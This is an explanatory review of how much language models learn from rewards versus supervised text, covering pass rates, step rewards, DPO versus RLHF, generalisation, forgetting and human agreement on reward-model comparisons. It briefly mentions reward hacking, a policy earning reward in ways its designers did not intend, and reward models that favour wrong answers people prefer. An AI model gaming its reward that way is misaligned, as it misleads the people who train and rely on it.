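Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token of text, the amount needed to pick that token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. A model that knows how common each token is has only about 11 bits left to learn, and one that can also use the preceding text has about 3. For reinforcement learning, Ord started from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit per rollout, which at that length is less than 0.0001 bits per token, or some 30,000 times less than the 3 bits from text. For software tasks on which an agent might write a million tokens, he estimated that the difference was a factor of around a million.

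As a check, Ord compared the storage in GPT-4's parameters with the length of its training text and again got about 3 bits per token. This estimate seems too high because it assumes each parameter stores about 30 bits. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a small model to memorise random tokens and could store only about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, text provides 0.4 bits per token, which is still thousands of times more than reinforcement learning provides.

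Ord cautioned that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less from either source. Developers can score partial success, but he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. He also noted that much of the information in text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters. He still expected the smaller amount of information in rewards to have an effect, mainly by making models' gains less broad. Reinforcement learning would make models very good at the tasks that developers chose, with fewer of the unplanned gains on other tasks that pre-training had brought.

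Later evidence fits the prediction better than the explanation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, with rewards on mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Supervised tuning on mathematics demonstrations, which supplies far more bits per token, damaged a wider range of other skills. How broadly training affects a model therefore seems to depend at least as much on the range of the training material as on the number of bits.

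The rewards from even a whole training run carry little information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each yield at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. It also estimates that the 5.3 million rollouts behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, yield at most 5.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photograph. If these estimates are right, a small number of parameters should be able to hold everything the rewards teach. The researchers tested this with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. On mathematics problems, their smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model, did as well as reinforcement learning on the whole network.

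### The effect of the pass rate

One bit per rollout is a best case. A reward that anyone could have predicted conveys almost nothing, so the average information depends on the pass rate p, the share of rollouts that succeed:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward gives an average of 1 bit of information when the pass rate is 50%. At 1%, a success gives 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred tries, while a failure gives 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits. For the question about primes, where the model began with a 30% chance of reaching 77, the average is 0.88 bits. By contrast, if there is only one right answer, showing it to the model gives log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the model's chance of finding that answer itself, so a demonstration gives the most information when the model would hardly ever have found the answer.

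| Pass rate | Average bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from seeing the right answer | Groups of eight rollouts with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 92% |

As the last column shows, a group of eight rollouts often provides no training signal when the pass rate is very low or very high. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or 92%, and at 99% they all succeed just as often. A group-relative method such as GRPO can't use either group, because it relies on differences in reward between rollouts. Ord points out that turning a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one could therefore take a lot of compute.

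*MAG* (2026) shows this effect in an agent trained to operate websites. Each round had 41 groups of rollouts. In the early rounds, the researchers added an expert's solution to the agent's own attempts, and rewards differed within nearly every group. Tasks with expert solutions ran out after three rounds in one version and five in another. After that, only the few tasks that the agent could already sometimes solve gave any signal.

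### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often changes a model within a few hundred steps, much faster than one would expect from these numbers. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on problems that require filtering a range of whole numbers and then, for example, counting or adding up those that remain. After 300 steps of GRPO, accuracy on new problems rose from 67% to 79%. The rewards for the 19,200 rollouts supplied at most 19,200 bits of information, or 2.4 kilobytes.

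A reward can train a model with few bits, most likely because those bits are all about what the developers want, while most of the bits in text are about other things. The next-token loss also depends on wording, layout and incidental facts, whose effects on a reward cancel out over many rollouts, as they did for "add" and "sum". A strong pre-trained model also needs only a small adjustment, because it already has most of the skills the task requires. By the same reasoning, rewards could not teach a language from scratch, because that would take far more bits than they carry.

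Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* and measure how small the adjustment can be. They trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which controlled fixed patterns of change throughout Qwen2.5-7B. With GRPO, accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%, and supervised tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

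Much of the gain may have come from learning the expected form of answer, because the same untrained model scores 88% on the same test elsewhere in the paper. The supervised runs also used solutions from the dataset instead of the model's own, so the source of the text, as well as the objective, could explain the difference between the methods. But training only 13 parameters also helped on harder problems, raising the average score across six mathematics tests from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% for training all 7.6 billion.

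Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter with supervised tuning and with GRPO on 2,000 three-digit additions. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They estimated how much each adapter had memorised by comparing how well it predicted the training answers with how well it predicted unseen ones, correcting for differences in difficulty. The adapter trained with supervised tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and the one trained with GRPO about 57.

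In a second task, they also planted secrets that the model could not work out from the prompt, such as a two-digit code for a named user. Supervised tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training data, at most 10 of the 1,536 answers sampled during GRPO were right. A model therefore learns facts it would not guess much better from text than from rewards. GRPO did memorise something from the additions, despite the limit of one bit per reward, because the model often wrote the correct answer and could learn from the text of each rewarded answer.

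More bits also don't guarantee more learning. Chaudhry also ran GRPO with a coin flip as the reward, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit per rollout, and accuracy fell from 67% to 48%. With a reward for stating any final answer, right or wrong, accuracy ended at 64%. Each of these controls was a single run.

### Supervised tuning on the model's own successes

Supporters of this explanation sometimes add, without citing results, that repeated supervised tuning on a model's own successful answers does worse than reinforcement learning. They take this as evidence that the advantage comes from the objective rather than the training data.

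*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that, with fresh samples, a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, a policy-gradient step points in the same direction as a supervised step on the successes. If two of eight rollouts succeed, both methods add up the same two terms, but the policy gradient divides the sum by eight instead of two. Under these conditions, irrelevant tokens add as much noise to one method as to the other. Any advantage of the policy gradient must therefore come from something else, such as a baseline that makes failed answers less probable, or more recent samples.

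Chaudhry tested the claim directly on 73 problems that the original model sometimes solved. The supervised method worked like STaR, with 192 answers to each problem. Chaudhry tried 27 combinations of settings and training problems for this method, but only one recipe for GRPO.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| One round of supervised tuning on successes | 66.9% |
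| Three rounds, with new samples each time | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

New samples closed about 30% of the gap. The rest may be due to what GRPO learned from failures, or to its drawing new samples at each of 300 steps instead of three times. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. GRPO also had more rollouts on these problems, but it led by 8 to 9 points on two other problem sets where the rollout counts were equal. These results come from one artificial task and one model.

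Other experiments found smaller differences. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), training only on correct answers was competitive with both GRPO and PPO. The researchers attributed most of GRPO's advantage to discarding prompts for which every answer was wrong. In *Aletheia* (2026), models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned to judge code. Training on fresh successes beat training on a fixed set of them by 13.6 percentage points for small models and 8.6 for large ones. But a method that used failures, with only partly fresh samples, did better still at every size.

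The claim is therefore too broad. A single round of supervised tuning on a model's own successes did clearly worse in Chaudhry's test. With frequent resampling, training on successes alone can come close to GRPO on some tasks, but on others, training on the failures as well helps.

### Ways to make the signal denser

Partial credit is the simplest way to get more information from a rollout. If a program has to pass ten tests, a score for the number passed has eleven possible values and carries up to 3.5 bits. It can also distinguish between rollouts that would otherwise all score zero. But someone has to find a measure of progress that actually leads towards the goal.

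A toy experiment in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, shows that rewarding near misses can slow learning. A small network had to learn a random number between 1 and N. When training showed it the number, it needed two attempts whatever N was. With only right or wrong as feedback, it needed 19 attempts for N = 10 and 129 for N = 100. When it was also rewarded for being close, it needed 7,004 attempts for N = 10 and had not learned the number after 10,000 for N = 100. The blogger thinks the network got stuck on guesses that earned partial credit. A version with language models mostly failed to train under either method, so the result only illustrates the risk of a badly chosen score.

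Step rewards score each step of an answer, so if the first five steps are right and the sixth is wrong, the first five can still earn reward. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared step labels with final-answer checks on grade-school mathematics. The two gave similar accuracy, and final-answer checks needed less labelling, but step labels led to fewer correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps on harder problems. They trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to choose among many answers to each problem. It chose a correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final results. They did not use the reward model for reinforcement learning.

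Because human labels for every step are expensive, later researchers generated the labels automatically. They had a model finish the solution several times from each step and scored the step by the share of attempts that reached the right answer. This saves human work, but the model has to generate many more attempts. DeepSeek's developers tried step rewards for R1 and abandoned them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also concluded that using a model to score steps leads to reward hacking, where the policy earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.

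If a stronger model is available, it can score every token. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes a rollout and a teacher model calculates the probability that it would have given each token in it. The score for a token is

log π_T(token) − log π(token)

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π the policy's. Suppose that the policy writes 78, to which it gave a probability of 0.7 and the teacher 0.01. The score is log(0.01/0.7), or −4.2. If both models gave "add" a probability of 0.5, its score is 0. So the teacher singles out the token that matters here, and it does so in the situations that the policy gets itself into, which also addresses exposure bias.

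In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported that this method needed 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning to reach the same performance. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The teacher must also process every rollout. Because the policy learns to match the teacher, the method is less useful to a developer whose policy is already the strongest model available.

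Developers can also raise the pass rate beforehand, without changing the reward, by training the model on more text that resembles the task, which is often called mid-training. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 10% gives almost six times as many bits per rollout and cuts the share of wasted groups from 92% to 43%. Supervised tuning can also raise the pass rate. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) deals with programming languages that have little training data. Most programs from its base model contained syntax errors, and GRPO stalled because the rewards barely differed. After supervised tuning, the programs ran and some passed more tests than others, so the rewards differed enough for GRPO to learn from them. Both methods require extra training and suitable text, which developers have to find or write, and the model can pick up any errors in that text.

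### What more compute buys

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much additional compute improves accuracy. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the reasoning model o1 improved from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute for answering. A hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 showed a roughly similar trend, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

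Ord argued that such increases had added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started from a tiny share of it. Judging by a chart from xAI, Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further scaling required large increases in total compute.

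This is thin evidence for such a large conclusion. The training curves come from one company and one mathematics competition, and they reflect the recipes of 2024 and 2025. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the recipe matters. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) on reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, and fitted the pass rate R at compute C to an S-shaped curve:

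R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If the curve runs from 0 to 100%, Ord's rule of thumb corresponds to a B of about 0.3, because the ratio of successes to failures rises 16-fold while compute rises 10,000-fold. Khatri and colleagues found that changes to the recipe could alter both B and A. Calculating the model's final outputs at higher numerical precision alone raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Model size mattered even more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a much larger model in the same experiments surpassed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning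 compute.

These results make Ord's estimate less general, since a better recipe or a larger model can change how much performance improves with added compute. But they are no more encouraging about any single recipe, because an S-shaped curve flattens, while the straight line Ord extended keeps rising until it reaches 100%.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and a curve that levels off to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that also included coding problems levelled off. Both shapes predicted mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores less reliably. A developer therefore can't tell from steady gains how close the ceiling is. Nobody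 has published a test of either shape over anything like the 10,000-fold range in Ord's estimate.

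## Could supervised training on the same judgments do as well?

In RLHF, human judgments shape the policy only indirectly, through a reward model that scores its rollouts. The comparisons already record which answers people prefer, so a developer might want to train the policy on them directly, without a reward model or rollouts. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed how to do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), now a common alternative to RLHF.

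### A policy as its own reward model

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π′(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward. Apart from a constant for each prompt, an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has raised its probability. Nobody can compute the constant, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. If s(y) stands for β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), the loss for a comparison in which the judge preferred A to B is

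loss = log(1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

This is the reward model's loss with s in place of r. Training on it raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the reference model. The training needs no rollouts or separate reward model.

In the worked example with β = 1, RLHF raised the probability of the bare 77 from 0.25 to 0.39 and that of the worked 77 from 0.05 to 0.21. Before rounding, those are increases by factors of 1.55 and 4.22, whose logarithms are 0.44 and 1.44. The logarithms differ by 1, the gap between the two rewards. DPO would reach the same ratio between the two factors from comparisons in which judges chose the worked answer over the bare one 73% of the time.

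RLHF and DPO have the same optimum because they minimise the same loss on the same comparisons. RLHF searches over reward functions and then turns the best one into a policy. DPO searches over policies, each of which implies a reward function. If both searches cover the same functions and reach the minimum, they end with the same policies. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for any number of comparisons, assuming that training finds the exact optimum and that the network can represent it.

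### Why the longer route is puzzling

Information theory also seems to strengthen the case against RLHF. According to the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. The reward model is derived from the comparisons, and its scores for new answers are derived from the reward model. Sampling from the policy adds only random numbers. RLHF therefore has no more information about the judges than DPO does, and it may lose some by compressing the comparisons into a reward model.

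Yet researchers had repeatedly found that online methods, which train on fresh samples from the policy, beat offline methods, which train on a fixed dataset. Some of those studies compared DPO with PPO, so the optimiser might have caused the difference. Swamy and colleagues ruled this out by using DPO with the same settings for both online and offline training.

The experiment used the dataset of Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and the task was to summarise the posts. The models came from Pythia, an open family, and had 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised tuning on about 117,000 examples, the offline and online routes used the same set of about 93,000 comparisons. The offline route trained the policy on them with DPO. The online route first trained a reward model on them, starting from the same tuned model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each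 post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst as if a person had compared them. The policy wrote all its summaries before this DPO training began, so the online route had only one round. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, with three training runs per method.

Online DPO won more often than offline DPO after the same number of training steps. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. When the researchers trained both methods on smaller and smaller shares of the comparisons, the online lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points. They had tuned offline DPO carefully enough to beat its published scores, so a weak baseline is unlikely to explain the lead. The online round also improved the training objective, which they calculated without GPT-4o.

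### Five explanations that fall short

Feedback on the policy's own answers may be more useful than feedback on someone else's, but Swamy and colleagues reply that here the feedback comes from a reward model trained only on the old comparisons. Given that reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling at all, though samples could still make the calculation easier in practice.

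A second explanation is that offline DPO controls the policy's probabilities only on answers in the dataset, so the policy may drift from the reference model on other answers. However, earlier researchers had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO and closed only part of the gap. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference model has little value. Both routes in this experiment used the same form of penalty.

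Redundant samples might also make the optimum easier to find, just as extra digits make a sudoku easier even when the original ones determine the solution. The researchers tested this by adding posts from the supervised dataset to the online round, which nearly tripled its training data, but the win rate barely changed. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because the first batch of samples could already have provided most of the benefit.

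The human comparisons cover summaries from many policies, and reward models might have an advantage if they use such varied data better. To test this, Swamy and colleagues made a narrower dataset in which all the summaries came from the supervised model and GPT-4o chose between them. A round of online training still improved the policy that offline DPO had trained on this dataset.

The remaining proposal, that reward models judge unfamiliar answers better than policies do, is true in these experiments. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model, the reward implied by a DPO policy, and an intermediate version that adds up token scores but has no reference model. The ordinary reward model agreed best with held-out human choices and the DPO reward agreed least. They ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. But all three started from the same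 tuned model and learned from the same comparisons, which leaves unexplained why the ordinary reward model learned better.

### Easier to judge than to write

Swamy and colleagues answer by pointing to the generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a few comparisons can teach a learner to judge routes, because it only needs to learn that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall. Finding a route takes many more comparisons, because the learner needs to know the right direction at every junction.

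The question about primes has the same structure. A judge can check whether the finished answer ends in 77, but a policy that has written "2, 3, 5" must already favour the next token that leads to the right sum. DPO's implied reward is built from these token probabilities, so learning that reward means learning to write the answer. The token scores resemble a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how good the outcome can be after each possible next step.

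This suggests why the equality between RLHF and DPO fails in practice. A reward model and a policy may be able to represent the same functions, but neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple ones. RLHF first finds a simple reward model that fits the comparisons. It then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward model, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. The researchers prove that a direct search restricted in the same way would find the same policy as RLHF, but they know of no practical way to impose the restriction except to train a reward model and optimise against it.

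A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was hardly better. This is evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. Further experiments tested whether online training would lose its advantage if judging were no easier than writing.

In one test, the policy had to write two-word summaries, which are so short that writing a good one should be about as easy as judging it. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 percentage point at most. In the other test, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. A judge would need to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The online round brought no improvement, but a second offline pass raised the score slightly, so the policy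 had not reached a ceiling.

Both results fit the hypothesis, the only one of the six that predicted them, but they also have more ordinary explanations. The researchers sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model repeat its most likely answers, so the best and worst of 25 two-word summaries may have been nearly identical. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict the wording of one person's summary, and poor rankings could have made the online round useless regardless of how hard the summaries were to write. The hypothesis also implies that the online lead should vanish with enough comparisons, but the lead stayed roughly constant at every dataset size they tried. They suggest that summarisation would need far more comparisons than they had. They did not test the prediction that the lead should grow on longer tasks, such as those of agents.

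### When rewards do add information

The data-processing argument applies to any fixed reward model, including one trained once on a checker's verdicts and then used in the checker's place. It doesn't apply to a checker that runs during training. When a policy writes a new program and the checker runs it, the result depends on how that program behaves, which no earlier comparison recorded. For the question about primes, the checker adds information from the answer key, and each verdict shows whether a particular piece of working led to 77.

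New human comparisons of the policy's latest answers also add information. A result for DPO against a fixed reward model is therefore weak evidence about whether supervised training could replace RLVR. Testing that would require giving the supervised method demonstrations or access to the same checker.

Demonstrations can also serve as a reward. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) had a base model write eight answers to each prompt and rewarded each one for its similarity in meaning to the human answer, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. Trained this way on 100,000 examples, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters won 26.3% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 21.0% after supervised tuning on the same examples. Using both methods in sequence raised the win rate to 30.7%.

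Other results were mixed. On a different dataset, supervised tuning cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a broad knowledge test from 33.0% to 23.1%, while training with the reward left it at 32.7%. On a coding test, supervised tuning raised the same model's score from 37.2% to 44.5%, while training with the reward raised it only to 40.2%. Two differences complicate the comparison. The embedding model adds outside knowledge of which texts mean the same thing, and supervised tuning used a learning rate ten to thirty times as high, which could itself damage old skills more.

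### New rules and unfamiliar scenes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of how well the two kinds of training carry over to new situations. In one task, a model must combine four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

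The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised tuning, then continued with either more supervised tuning or PPO, using equal amounts of compute. The table shows percent accuracy under conditions that differed from training. For changed directions, the accuracy is per step.

| Change between training and test | Starting point | More supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
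| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New York to other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved every result and further supervised tuning worsened every one, but the size of the improvement depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from the checker. On the text card game, ten rounds of checking gave a gain of 6.0 points under the new rule, while a single round gave only 0.5. Reinforcement learning also needed the initial supervised tuning. Without it, every run failed because the checker couldn't score the model's rambling answers.

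Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of supervised tuning and looked for its cause. They told tuned models that a new rule applied but scored their answers by the old one. In most cases, the models did about as well as in training, so they had learned to ignore the rule in the prompt. This is an understandable result of training in which the rule never changes. The researchers then varied the rule from example to example and, separately, added written reasoning to the demonstrations. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on the card game, in percent:

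| Training | Original rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning, one rule | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Supervised tuning can therefore match or beat reinforcement learning on most of these tests. Lin and colleagues emphasise varied prompts, but on the rule that Chu and colleagues used, where the face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts alone reached only 6%. The improvement came from adding written reasoning, which the researchers took from a Qwen3-8B model they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers per problem from that model and kept the correct ones, so the supervised model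 was learning from the products of reinforcement learning. On their other task, a box-pushing puzzle, Llama trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of puzzles like those in training, so the supervised lead there is weak evidence for supervised tuning.

In the unfinished draft *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) propose that reinforcement learning mostly restores abilities lost during supervised tuning. They tested models throughout training on the same card game. Accuracy under the new rule rose early in supervised tuning and then fell, while accuracy under the original rule kept rising. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy under the new rule peaked at 17.5%, fell to 9.0% and recovered to 15.4% with reinforcement learning. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 19.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. Neither model surpassed its early peak, so a developer could have had at least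 the same accuracy under the new rule by stopping supervised tuning sooner, though accuracy under the original rule would have been lower.

The researchers also recovered 70 to 80% of the performance under the new rule without any reward, by restoring part of the earlier weights. Both they and Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could not repair a model after too much supervised tuning. Repair seems a good explanation for the small gains on the card game, but a less plausible one for the jump from 16.7% to 77.8% in unfamiliar cities, where the best earlier system had reached 44%.

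### Old skills

Training on a new task can also damage unrelated skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare GRPO and supervised tuning at equal performance on the new task. GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, left the old skills almost unchanged. Supervised tuning had to damage the old skills much more to reach similar performance on the new task.

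The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, measured on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. For the language models, it explained 71%. (They measured KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the old model's answers. The usual penalty averages over the new model's, and in the small experiment it predicted forgetting almost as well.)

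The question about primes shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the old model. Let p be the original model's chance of a right answer, and let π_c be that model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. For any policy q that gives only right answers,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π_c) + log(1/p)

The last term is the same for every such policy, and the other reaches its minimum of zero when q equals π_c. The nearest policy that is always right is therefore the original model with its errors filtered out. In the example, p is 0.30, and filtering gives the bare 77 a probability of 0.83 and the worked 77 a probability of 0.17, at a distance of 1.2 nats from the original model. A model that learned perfectly from demonstrations with full working would always give the worked 77, at a distance of 3.0 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under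 simplifying conditions, that policy gradients with a right-or-wrong reward converge to the nearest policy. The nearest policy isn't necessarily the best, since many readers would prefer the worked answer.

Researchers trained a model on the chemistry questions with four methods to find out which feature of reinforcement learning mattered. 1–0 Reinforce trains the model only on its own right answers. For SimPO, an offline preference method, they used wrong answers from another model as negative examples.

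| | Right answers only | Wrong answers as negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own, fresh answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | Supervised tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Training on fresh answers from the model reduced forgetting, and negative examples made little difference. This contradicts Lai and colleagues, who also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but credited the negative examples. The four-way test covers only one task and one small model, but two other results support it. When Shenfeld and colleagues tuned a model on answers from a second model that had already been through reinforcement learning, the first forgot no more than the second had. In the image experiment, supervised labels they chose to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement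 learning.

Later papers mostly confirm the pattern but differ on the cause. In *GFT* (2026), supervised tuning of small mathematics models lowered their scores on other arithmetic tests and moved them furthest from the original models, while GRPO largely preserved both their scores and their closeness to the originals. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability even though its KL divergence was larger than the supervised model's. If that result holds for more models and tasks, divergence cannot be the whole explanation.

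The source of the demonstrations also matters. Cheng and colleagues used answers from Qwen3-32B to tune both Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Gemma lost a much broader range of skills than Qwen3-14B did, which they attribute to its style of answer matching Qwen3-32B's less closely. The tuned Qwen3-14B even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

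Supervised training can also avoid forgetting without any reward. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a very small model learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition one after another. Mixing in text that the model had written itself eliminated the forgetting. When a model with 205 million parameters was trained further on mathematical text, a KL penalty on text it had written itself greatly reduced the forgetting. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats generalisation as a matter of data and, for models that read images, proposes filtering the supervised examples.

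### Own answers, wrong answers and rewards

Training on a model's own outputs, called on-policy data, is mainly what protects its old skills. This protection doesn't require negative examples or a reward. But a model's own answers don't teach it a new task unless something distinguishes the good ones from the bad. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this for SPIN, a method that treats demonstrations as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. In SPIN's simplest form, the model's own answers cancel out on average, leaving ordinary supervised tuning.

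Negative examples are the weakest explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage. They cannot explain why RLHF beats DPO, because both methods learn from rejected answers, and they had little effect on forgetting in the chemistry test. Some of the experiments on training with a model's own successes suggest that negative examples may still help a model learn the new task.

The reward adds scores for answers that no person has judged. A fixed reward model uses the old comparisons to score new answers, and the online method that did this beat DPO by 10 to 12 points in the summarisation experiment. The experiment does not show how much of that gain came from the reward model and how much from fresh samples, because the online method always used both. When a checker provides the reward, reinforcement learning can also find working that was in no demonstration. Supervised tuning can then pass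 that working on to another model with little or no loss, as happened in the card game.

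## How far can a reward learned from human judgments be trusted?

In the summarisation experiment, a reward model fitted to old comparisons scored new summaries well enough to improve the policy. Its scores may not stay reliable as training continues, because the model is estimated from a limited number of human choices and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are too high. Even a reward model that correctly predicts what people prefer can reward wrong answers, because people sometimes prefer them.

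### Whose judgments, and how often they agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that any two contractors comparing answers for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. Their reward model matched a contractor's choice 72% of the time, or 70% if its training data included none of that contractor's comparisons. A reward model with 52 billion parameters also matched about 72% of the choices in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons by crowdworkers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*).

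Even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would score below 100%, because some contractors disagree with the majority. The highest possible score depends on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. If every comparison were equally hard, an agreement rate of 73% would mean that each contractor sided with the majority 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), and a perfect reward model would score 84%. If the contractors were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but a perfect reward model would score only 73%. The InstructGPT reward model's score may therefore have been close to the highest possible or about 12 points below it.

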